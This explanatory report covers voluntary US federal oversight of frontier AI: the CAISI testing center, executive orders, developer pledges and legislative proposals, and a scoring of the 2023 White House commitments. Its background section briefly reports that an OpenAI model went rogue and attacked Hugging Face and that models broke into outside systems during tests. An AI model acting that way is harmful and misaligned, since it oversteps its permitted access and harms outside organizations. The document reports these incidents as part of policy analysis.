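# Voluntary federal oversight of frontier AI developers: what they have promised and who has paid for it

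## Background: who oversees frontier AI in the United States, and what counts as a commitment

Under voluntary federal oversight of frontier AI, American AI companies let the US government test, review or comment on their most capable systems, although no federal law requires it. The first large arrangement dates from July 2023, when seven companies gave the White House a list of written promises. Companies then made testing agreements with a small office in the Commerce Department. An executive order on early access to new models came next, and in September 2026 AI company leaders signed a safety accord at the White House. Congress has considered making some of this compulsory but has not yet passed a law.

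A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The American companies usually named are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A model is the trained system that a company builds into products such as chatbots. The term "frontier model" is loosely defined. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes frontier models simply as the largest and most capable systems. Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets a sharper definition for one federal purpose. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which systems are "covered frontier models", using a test of their cyber capabilities that is classified, so the public cannot see where the threshold is. A model that was excellent at biology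 but poor at breaking into computers would presumably not be covered.

### Why governments want to test the models

An AI model's abilities emerge in training, and its developer learns what they are largely by testing. Some of these abilities affect national security, above all the ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. Cyberattacks have been the most pressing risk in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests that summer, and that some of the affected organizations never noticed.

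The main argument for testing models before release is that it gives defenders time. A model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, and a government that gets access some weeks early can help banks, hospitals and utilities repair their systems first. President Trump's June order reflects this aim. Besides giving the government access, a developer can work with officials to pick "trusted partners" who get the model before everyone else.

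Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* compares AI oversight to car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. Government testers cannot buy an unreleased model as they would a car, so they depend on the developer for access. The version that later goes on sale has safeguards that hide part of what it can do. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* notes that developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards for this reason.

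Methods for evaluating AI are also less settled than crash tests. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks without a person prompting each step), told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent ended up booking the right flight. An agent can pass that check despite making a huge mistake along the way.

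### The federal testing center

The office that does this work is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. NIST lists the office as its own, and the head of NIST is also the office's acting director, though the Associated Press calls the office "an independent division" of the department.

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation, pro-science". In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that CAISI's core function, evaluating frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical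 risks, had stayed largely the same.

In autumn 2026 the center received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Researchers use that term for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability. The order uses it only for what federal law already defines as AI, TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, so the new name does not signal a change in the center's subject.

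NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the center's duties. The center is the industry's main point of contact in the government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helps write guidelines and voluntary standards. It also assesses foreign systems, including for backdoors, and represents American interests abroad against regulation that the administration considers burdensome. Its staff therefore both examine the industry and advocate for it. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, some of them still unreleased. It has a budget of about $10 million a year and has had no permanent director since this summer.

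No statute establishes the center, and the executive branch can rewrite the instructions that set its duties. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies is legally obliged to listen to the center's staff. A House bill, H.R. 9363, would put the center into law, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also give the center its fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would again be abbreviated as CAISI. Draft text from the House Science Committee (2026) would let the commerce secretary study whether to move the center out of NIST. By mid-September none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor, and Representative Jay Obernolte, the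 sponsor of H.R. 9363, was hoping for a vote in December. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) also has a subtitle on the center.

### Other offices with a say

The center is the main office for testing, but the largest federal interventions of 2026 came from other parts of the government. Trump assigned the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design the June access scheme. NIST has only a consulting role, through the commerce secretary. Officials finished the scheme in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not made it public.

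The government also has compulsory powers. About two weeks after the June order, the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not block foreign users alone, so it withdrew both models worldwide. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month. The center seems to have tested one of the models days before the administration imposed the controls, but by Transformer's account its findings had little influence on the decision. Routine testing is voluntary, but officials used these emergency powers without published criteria.

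The White House has since become more involved. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend a federal response. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center prominence and money.

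### Five things that pass for a commitment

Saying that a company "backs oversight" can mean any of five different things. Suppose a fictional company, Tern Labs, has trained a model that it suspects is good at breaking into computer networks.

Tern's chief executive tells a Senate committee that the government ought to test such models. That is a *statement of support*, a public declaration in favor of some form of oversight. It does not oblige the company to do anything, so Tern could release the model untested the next morning without breaking a promise. The same is true of more far-reaching statements. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory outside testing, with governments able to block high-risk releases. Later that month he refused a request from senior officials to withdraw his company's models, arguing that the flaw in question was too narrow to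 justify it. He may have been right both times, but his proposal did not settle how Anthropic would respond to such a request.

Tern then signs a paper at the White House promising to test every new model for hacking ability before release. This is a *pledge*, a written promise that a company makes to a government about its own conduct, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Critics can now quote the promise if Tern breaks it.

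The next step is an *access agreement*, a signed arrangement under which a developer lets government staff test a model, often before release. Tern gives the center three weeks with the model, with its safeguards turned off. Testing a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before the public can use it is called a pre-release evaluation. This is the first time anyone outside Tern learns something about the model, but the agreement in this example doesn't let the center delay the release, whatever it finds.

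The center has two people free, but a proper test needs ten people and a lot of computing power. Somebody has to provide the *financing*, and Tern's testimony and signature don't do that. OpenAI's call this year for policymakers to give the center more money counts as a statement of support, not financing, because it asked for public funds.

Finally, Congress passes a law that bars Tern from releasing a model until the government has tested it and imposes a fine for each day of violation. Tern now has a *binding obligation*, which is a duty set by law, regulation or enforceable contract, with a consequence for breach. The law also applies to Tern's rival, which had not praised oversight or signed any agreement.

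A mandatory review can still fail if the agency responsible for it is underfunded. In November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill to require NSA review of powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. If the agency lacked the money to finish a review on time, the developer could therefore release the model before the review was complete.

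### Who pays, and for what

"Financed" has two senses, and press releases seldom make clear which one applies. A company can pay for its own compliance, such as the salaries of its safety staff or the fees of a third-party auditor, an outside organization that the developer usually chooses and pays to check its safety practices. Alternatively, taxpayers or the industry can pay for the government's ability to check the company. If Tern announces that it will spend $50 million on safety testing, the center may not gain any engineers.

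Outside firms paid by developers can find faults that the developers have missed. Gottheimer, who wants mandatory reviews, agrees that these firms help but argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to stand in for the government. A more basic problem, according to the Associated Press, is that developers can limit the firms' access and do without their evaluations. A public examiner with its own budget does not lose income by displeasing a developer, but it may still need the developer's permission to see the model.

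In Congress, authorizing a program and funding it are separate steps. An authorization is a law that creates a program or permits spending up to a stated sum, without providing the money. An appropriation provides the money. The House bill would authorize $20 million a year for the center for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, but passing it would not by itself provide any money. For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center, according to Roll Call. Congress can also appropriate money without an authorization, and the center has received money for several years although no statute establishes it. A president cannot appropriate money by order, and Trump made his June order "subject to the availability of appropriations".

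Companies could also support government oversight through user fees and in-kind contributions. A user fee is a charge that a regulated company must pay toward the cost of the agency that reviews it, such as the fees drug makers pay to the Food and Drug Administration. An in-kind contribution is non-cash help, such as model access, computing credits or staff time. By this definition, every access agreement already includes an in-kind contribution, because the developer supplies the model. The center therefore does not have to pay for the model, but it still pays the wages of the people who run the tests.

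### Four questions to ask of a promise

Is the promise specific enough that the company could break it? Can an outsider check it? Has anyone paid for the checking? What happens if the company breaks the promise?

Tern's pledge to test every model before release does not specify who does the testing or for how long, so one afternoon's work by a junior employee would satisfy it. Real documents are loose in the same way. Under the June order, developers can give the government access for "up to 30 days", and a single day is within that limit. In the Biden years, companies undertook to promote "safe, secure, and transparent development". Taken alone, that phrase is vaguer still, and it is hard to think of conduct that would plainly violate it.

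To check whether a company kept a commitment, outsiders need the text of the commitment and evidence of what the company did. They lacked the text while the August testing scheme remained unpublished. As for evidence, the Associated Press reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform. That same month, NIST carried advice from the center, under its new name, on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, but such general advice does not show whether a company kept its word about a particular model.

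Budgets and staff show whether a commitment has been funded, and it can be funded only in part. The consequences of breaking a commitment distinguish the binding duty from the rest most clearly. PYMNTS notes that the September accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audits. A company that broke it could still damage its reputation or lose the goodwill of an administration that has shown it can restrict a model within days. Those losses would be real, but nobody can predict how large they would be or whether they would affect every company equally.

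### Main dates

- July 2023: Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute.
- May 2026: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign testing agreements with the center.
- June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary early access to frontier models.
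- September 2026: AI company leaders sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

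## Statements of support: what developers say they want from the federal government

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should regulate companies like his. He suggested a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. He also wanted tests that a model would have to pass before release, and audits by independent experts. Such a scheme would let the government refuse a company permission, so the testimony is useful for comparison with what developers have asked for since.

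Two years later, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how a heavy-handed system of prior government approval would affect America's position in AI, and Altman said it would be disastrous. The question was loaded, and Altman may have been thinking of European rules rather than his own proposal. But a license is a form of prior approval, so this answer is hard to reconcile with his earlier one.

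OpenAI and Anthropic have since published detailed proposals for federal law. Both companies want mandatory testing, but they disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release.

### OpenAI's blueprint, clause by clause

In June 2026, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a nine-page blueprint for a federal framework. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier safety laws, and OpenAI wants Congress to adopt their common requirements nationwide, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

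Under the plan, Congress would make the federal testing center, now a small office, permanent and give it enough money to test frontier models, write standards and certify outside assessors. Its director would report to the commerce secretary or another cabinet-level official. The center could hire specialists quickly at competitive pay, draw on staff and data from the national security agencies, and run tests on classified computers.

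OpenAI wants policymakers to "appropriate funding" for the center, so taxpayers would pay for it. OpenAI names no sum and does not propose a user fee on developers. It also wants the center to give grants, again from public money, to new assessment organizations. Developers would pay for their own compliance, including their auditors, but unless Congress decided otherwise, they would contribute no money to the center that tests their models.

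OpenAI accepts a legal duty to submit its most capable models to the center before public release, but only once the center has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". The company argues that a new institution should take on responsibilities gradually, as it gains the people and equipment to carry them out. However, the blueprint includes no date, staffing level or official responsible for deciding that the center is ready. If Congress kept the center small, the duty might never take effect, without any developer breaking a promise.

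Once the duty applied, the center would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how risky the finished system is. It could recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. In *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority*, a newsletter from the same month, OpenAI said it did not want a regulator with that power. The developer would decide what to do, but would have to publish the center's findings and its own response to them. That would put some pressure on the company, because the public would see if it ignored the center's advice. But this arrangement is much weaker than the license of 2023. It is also hard to reconcile with a principle OpenAI states in the same blueprint, that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards.

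The law would also set a deadline for each evaluation. If the center missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty, much as under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, and the fictional Tern Labs and two rivals submit models in the same week, but the center has enough staff to test only one. Once the deadline passes, the other two companies can release their models before the government has finished testing them, and all three companies will have obeyed the law. There is a good argument for some clause of this kind, because without it an underfunded agency could delay a product for months, and an administration that disliked a company could block its model by never finishing the test. But whether a model was fully tested before release would then depend on the center's budget, which OpenAI asks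 others to provide.

Large developers would also hire an independent third party each year to audit whether they had met the legal requirements and followed their own published safety framework. Since each company writes its own framework, a company with a weak one could still pass the audit. OpenAI separately proposes periodic technical assessments by organizations that the center certifies. Early priorities for these assessments would include progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

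OpenAI wants Congress to preempt, or override, state laws on the same risks once the federal framework is in place. States could still legislate on matters such as youth protection and electricity. But the framework might count as "in place" before the center had grown enough to carry out the framework's central requirement, the evaluation of models before release. Until it had, developers would have to meet federal requirements for reports, audits and security measures, but neither the states nor the federal government would require them to have their models tested for frontier safety.

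Other clauses would bind developers more tightly. OpenAI accepts mandatory reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and security rules for model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. It wants enforceable consequences for companies that break the rules, and it opposes blanket protection from lawsuits. It also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognized safety evaluation. A developer that skipped evaluation could therefore lose the government as a customer but could still sell to others.

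### OpenAI's later requests

In July, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was mostly worried about the states doing too much. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) warned them against "policy creep" and argued that they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. He called a federal proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan a productive step and said many of its provisions deserved support. This is a favorable response, but it leaves OpenAI free to oppose the final text.

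Lehane's tone changed after the summer's security incidents. On September 9, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules and urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned. He wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He wanted the law to require developers to monitor their models for behavior that violates human intent, and governments to set shared safety thresholds for when development should slow or stop. These requests go beyond the June blueprint, but Lehane still referred Congress to it for the framework itself, and he did not ask for a government power to block releases.

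On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more ambitious proposal that was vaguer about the law. *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* reports that developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

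InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI left open who would enforce its proposed limits and what role governments would have. The company also favors basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI computed its published scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, and any government would struggle to enforce a limit that only the company can measure.

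### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic used to ask for less than it does now. Amodei explains in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. By mid-2026 Amodei thought the risks had become clear enough to regulate, above all because of what Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could do in cybersecurity.

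Amodei modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which does not let an airliner carry passengers until it meets safety standards. Every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would be tested for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency or government-licensed private organizations would do the testing. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. Amodei wanted this power to cover only these four risks, with protections against political favoritism. His proposal is close to what Altman proposed in 2023. OpenAI's blueprint, from the same month as Amodei's proposal, does not give the center the power to block or reverse releases.

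In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei listed three steps, each of which includes a request to government. First, Anthropic promised to host outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Second, he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of that coordination is legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Third, he wanted the United States and other democracies to seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that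 companies should set voluntary standards in parallel with government action, because legislation takes time.

Amodei turned these requests into an outline for a law on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace for the whole industry. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Amodei now wants the government to be able to block a frontier model's training and its use inside the company, as well as its commercial release. Officials would have to follow a well-defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Covering internal use matters because a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and a test before public release would come too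 late to catch that.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period before a much more capable model is allowed to help improve its successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* puts the period under discussion at 60 to 90 days. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, thinks this is too short and that AI progress could still accelerate dramatically.

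Amodei also disagrees with OpenAI on state law. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Complying with the law would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused through carelessness. OpenAI also rejects blanket immunity, so the two companies disagree more sharply about preemption and the power to block.

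### Google, Microsoft, xAI and Meta

The other large developers have offered fewer specifics. Common Dreams calls Amodei's November proposal more detailed and more explicit about limits than anything from Google, Microsoft or xAI. Google made its clearest request in comments to the White House in March 2025, when it asked for federal legislation to prevent a patchwork of state laws on frontier AI. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis published a paper in July 2026 whose ideas Lehane called thoughtful, and he supported Amodei's September plan, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Microsoft proposed a licensing system for highly capable models in May 2023, the month of Altman's testimony.

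Elon Musk, who leads xAI, answered Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right." Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither man endorsed the whole plan and that Musk did not mention any policy. His reply therefore leaves unclear whether xAI would accept a government veto over its releases.

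In September, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need a joint slowdown and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. His example supports the view that a company can hold itself back, but it does not address companies that choose not to. Trump also rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in National Review, described a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

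### The argument that support is cheap

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for a message that is free to send and does not bind the sender. A listener has reason to believe such a message only to the extent that both sides want the same outcome. Critics apply the term to AI companies' statements of support because the statements are free to make, the companies can withdraw them at will, and the terms they ask for suit them.

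A developer can easily publish an essay asking for a law, but it could lose money if Congress passed that law. The risk depends on how likely the law is to be enacted, and so far the odds have been poor. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation that Congress passed. As long as a veto looks certain, a company can ask for strict rules with little risk of having to follow them. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, is more hopeful. She thinks some Republicans may now work with Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January 2027. If she is right, making the same requests will soon be riskier.

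Altman's record shows that a company can change its position. His 2023 testimony was on the record, but it did not keep OpenAI from proposing a center without the power to block. OpenAI's usual critics would reply that senators can quote a chief executive's own words back to him, but companies seem willing to accept that embarrassment. Positions have also moved toward stricter rules. In September OpenAI endorsed four California bills, and Lehane acknowledged that the company had previously declined to endorse some of them and had reconsidered because models had become so much more capable.

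Several terms in OpenAI's blueprint support critics' charge that developers propose rules that suit themselves. The public would fund the center, the center could not stop a release, a missed deadline would free the developer to proceed, and state laws on the same risks would be preempted. The whistleblower protections and enforceable penalties are less convenient for OpenAI. Amodei's proposals fit the charge even less, since a government that can forbid internal training could seriously damage Anthropic's business.

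Endorsing a specific bill is stronger evidence of a company's support than endorsing a principle, which the company can interpret as it likes. Both OpenAI and Anthropic say they supported the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI also endorsed four bills in September, but the legislature had already passed them, so the company could at most influence whether the governor signed them. One would place duties on firms that make synthetic DNA, another would place them mainly on AI auditors, and a third would set up a process for approving independent assessors. Only the fourth, on children's use of companion chatbots, would clearly impose duties on companies that run chatbots. The endorsements are still some evidence of support, but most of the burden of these bills would fall on others.

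Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the policy group LawAI, agrees with much of what Amodei writes but criticizes Anthropic's record. According to Bullock, as reported by Common Dreams, Anthropic has supported only one federal bill on AI safety. It was an industry draft from October 2026 that would have preempted certain state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. If Bullock is right, the bill Anthropic backed in October was roughly the opposite of what its chief executive requested in November. Amodei also supports three bills to keep advanced chips from China, but those would restrict China's developers rather than Anthropic.

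Bullock expects Anthropic to keep opposing strong legislation. To test this, he proposes that someone write the federal bill Amodei's essay describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill. Amodei has promised to make passing as much of his plan as possible one of his top priorities. The test is fair and would work equally well for OpenAI's blueprint.

### The objection that rules protect the largest firms

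Critics on the right often object to regulation because they believe the companies sincerely want it. Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of the agency that regulates it. Carney's *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), in the Washington Examiner, argues that the big AI companies do not need to capture anything because big business originated the regulations. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) likewise asks who stands to benefit most from the rules Amodei proposes. When Amodei published his June essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that opponents would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

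Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, so compliance takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. Suppose that audits, security measures and reports cost $5 million a year. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01 percent of it on them. A startup with $20 million in revenue would spend 25 percent, and might give up or sell itself to the larger company.

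OpenAI and Anthropic reply that the startup would be exempt. Lehane wants frontier safety rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" that develop the most capable systems. Amodei's computing-power threshold would have a similar effect, since small companies can rarely afford to train models on that scale. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to reduce the burden on young companies that do not work at the frontier. Lehane adds that large laboratories already write most of their own rules for frontier risks, so public standards would reduce their power.

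This answers the objection for most small firms, such as those that build products on top of someone else's model. It is less convincing for a company trying to catch up with the leaders. Such a company would cross the threshold just as it became a serious competitor, and would then face the full cost of compliance with a fraction of its rivals' income.

Some people who want much stricter rules also raise a version of the capture objection. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be. A regulator that approved models one by one could therefore give companies "a stamp of approval" for continuing dangerously. On this view, the largest developers would gain even if the rules cost them a great deal, because the public would trust their products more than it should.

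The two complaints would require different policies. Congress could protect challengers by raising the threshold or phasing in the duties as a company grows. But Lehane wants obligations to match a model's capabilities and risks, which would mean holding a small company to the same duties as a large one if its model is equally dangerous.

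## Written pledges of 2023 and 2024, and how far they were kept

American AI companies made two large sets of written pledges in 2023 and 2024, the first to the Biden White House and the second at a summit in Seoul. Outsiders can check written pledges against a company's later actions more easily than testimony or essays, and researchers have since scored both sets. Most companies did at least part of what they promised, but the wording was often so loose that it is hard to say much more.

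### The eight White House commitments

Seven companies made the first pledges in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, which means having staff and outside experts attack them to find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards;
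2. work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. invest in security that protects unreleased model weights from hackers and from insiders;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses, for example by paying bounties;
5. develop watermarks or other ways to show that sound or images came from AI;
6. report publicly what their models can do, where they fall short, and what people should and should not use them for;
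7. prioritize research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI systems that help with major problems, such as climate change and cancer.

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced in September that eight more companies had signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. xAI is not among them.

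The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally ended the pledges, and Congress has not passed a law to replace them. They are presumably still in effect, although a company could argue that California's frontier safety law has replaced some of them.

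None of the eight commitments provides money for government oversight. The companies promised to invest in security, but this meant spending on their own systems. The White House also set up no way to monitor what the companies did. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a serious design flaw.

### How the wording limits the promises

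Several commitments require only effort, so a company can "work toward" sharing information for years without sharing any, or prioritize research without finishing any. The second commitment is especially loose about governments. Its heading mentions them, but its concrete promise is to establish or join a forum where companies develop shared safety standards. Companies would engage with governments "as appropriate", and none promised to let the government test a model.

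Other commitments have narrower gaps. Companies agreed to red-team "major public releases", which excludes models they use only internally. They also agreed to publish the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, but only as far as they responsibly could. This exception is sensible, since a detailed report on how a model helps with weapons could itself be dangerous, but the company decides when it applies.

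The third commitment is more exact. It requires a company to limit access to model weights to people who need it for their jobs, run a robust program for detecting insider threats, and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. There is no inspector, although one could check all of these measures.

In July 2023, the companies' testing, security and reporting pledges covered generative models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", represented by released models such as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2. In September, according to Wang and colleagues, the White House changed the definition to models more powerful than the best one the signing company had produced.

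A model can meet one definition but not the other. Suppose the fictional Tern Labs was well behind GPT-4 in 2023 and then released a better model that was still behind. Tern could have released it without any red-teaming under the July definition, but had to red-team it under the September definition because it was the company's best model yet. Now suppose Tern led the industry and released a second model slightly weaker than its best. Neither definition covers that model, even if it is far more capable than anything on sale a year earlier.

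It is also unclear whether "current" in the July definition refers to the day of signing or the day of release. The pledge covers almost every leading model since 2023 if it means the day of signing, but only a model that beats all its rivals if it means the day of release. Under the second reading, a developer in second place would not have to red-team its new models or report on them, though it would still have the more general duties, such as research on risks to society.

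### Scoring sixteen companies

Wang, Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, then at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, published the first comprehensive study of the commitments in August 2025. They turned each of 30 phrases from the commitments into a yes-or-no question, which they call an indicator. They answered every question for each of 16 companies, making 480 judgments.

The researchers collected the companies' own publications, including blog posts, technical reports, product policies and descriptions of bug bounties, and used an AI search service to find documents they had missed. They ignored press reports and leaks, so each company could control its score through what it chose to publish. They counted only documents available by the end of 2024. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

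Two of the researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, or about 76 percent. All four then discussed the rest until they agreed. Much of the initial disagreement came from ambiguity in the commitments. Since two people who had studied the text closely disagreed about a quarter of the cases, a company and a critic will probably disagree about more.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed only about five months before the cutoff. One indicator is worth about three points, so the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic reflects a single judgment and means very little. The gap between the leaders and the rest is more meaningful. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry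 association for frontier safety, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

The scores for each commitment vary even more than the scores for each company:

| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 23% |
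| Reporting by outsiders | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Watermarks and provenance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 55% |
| Help with major problems | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 35% |

The high score for watermarks is partly an artifact of the scoring, which automatically gave full marks to companies that did not make audio or image models. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. The eight companies that did make them still averaged 84 percent, higher than for any other commitment. This promise was easier to keep because an industry standard for labeling content already existed. Many of the eight used it, and six sat on its steering committee.

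### Model weights, indicator by indicator

The third commitment shows how Wang and colleagues reached their scores. They divided it into three indicators.

Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI received credit for the secure environment. Amazon, for example, had described how it protects model weights on its cloud service. Nvidia sells security services but had not clearly said that it uses them on its own models, so it received no point.

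For the insider threat program, they credited only Anthropic, whose published safety policy referred to one. They found nothing comparable from OpenAI.

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI received credit for limits on access. OpenAI had described an internal service called AccessManager that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including model weights. Anthropic did not receive credit because its policy discussed access controls in general and did not mention weights.

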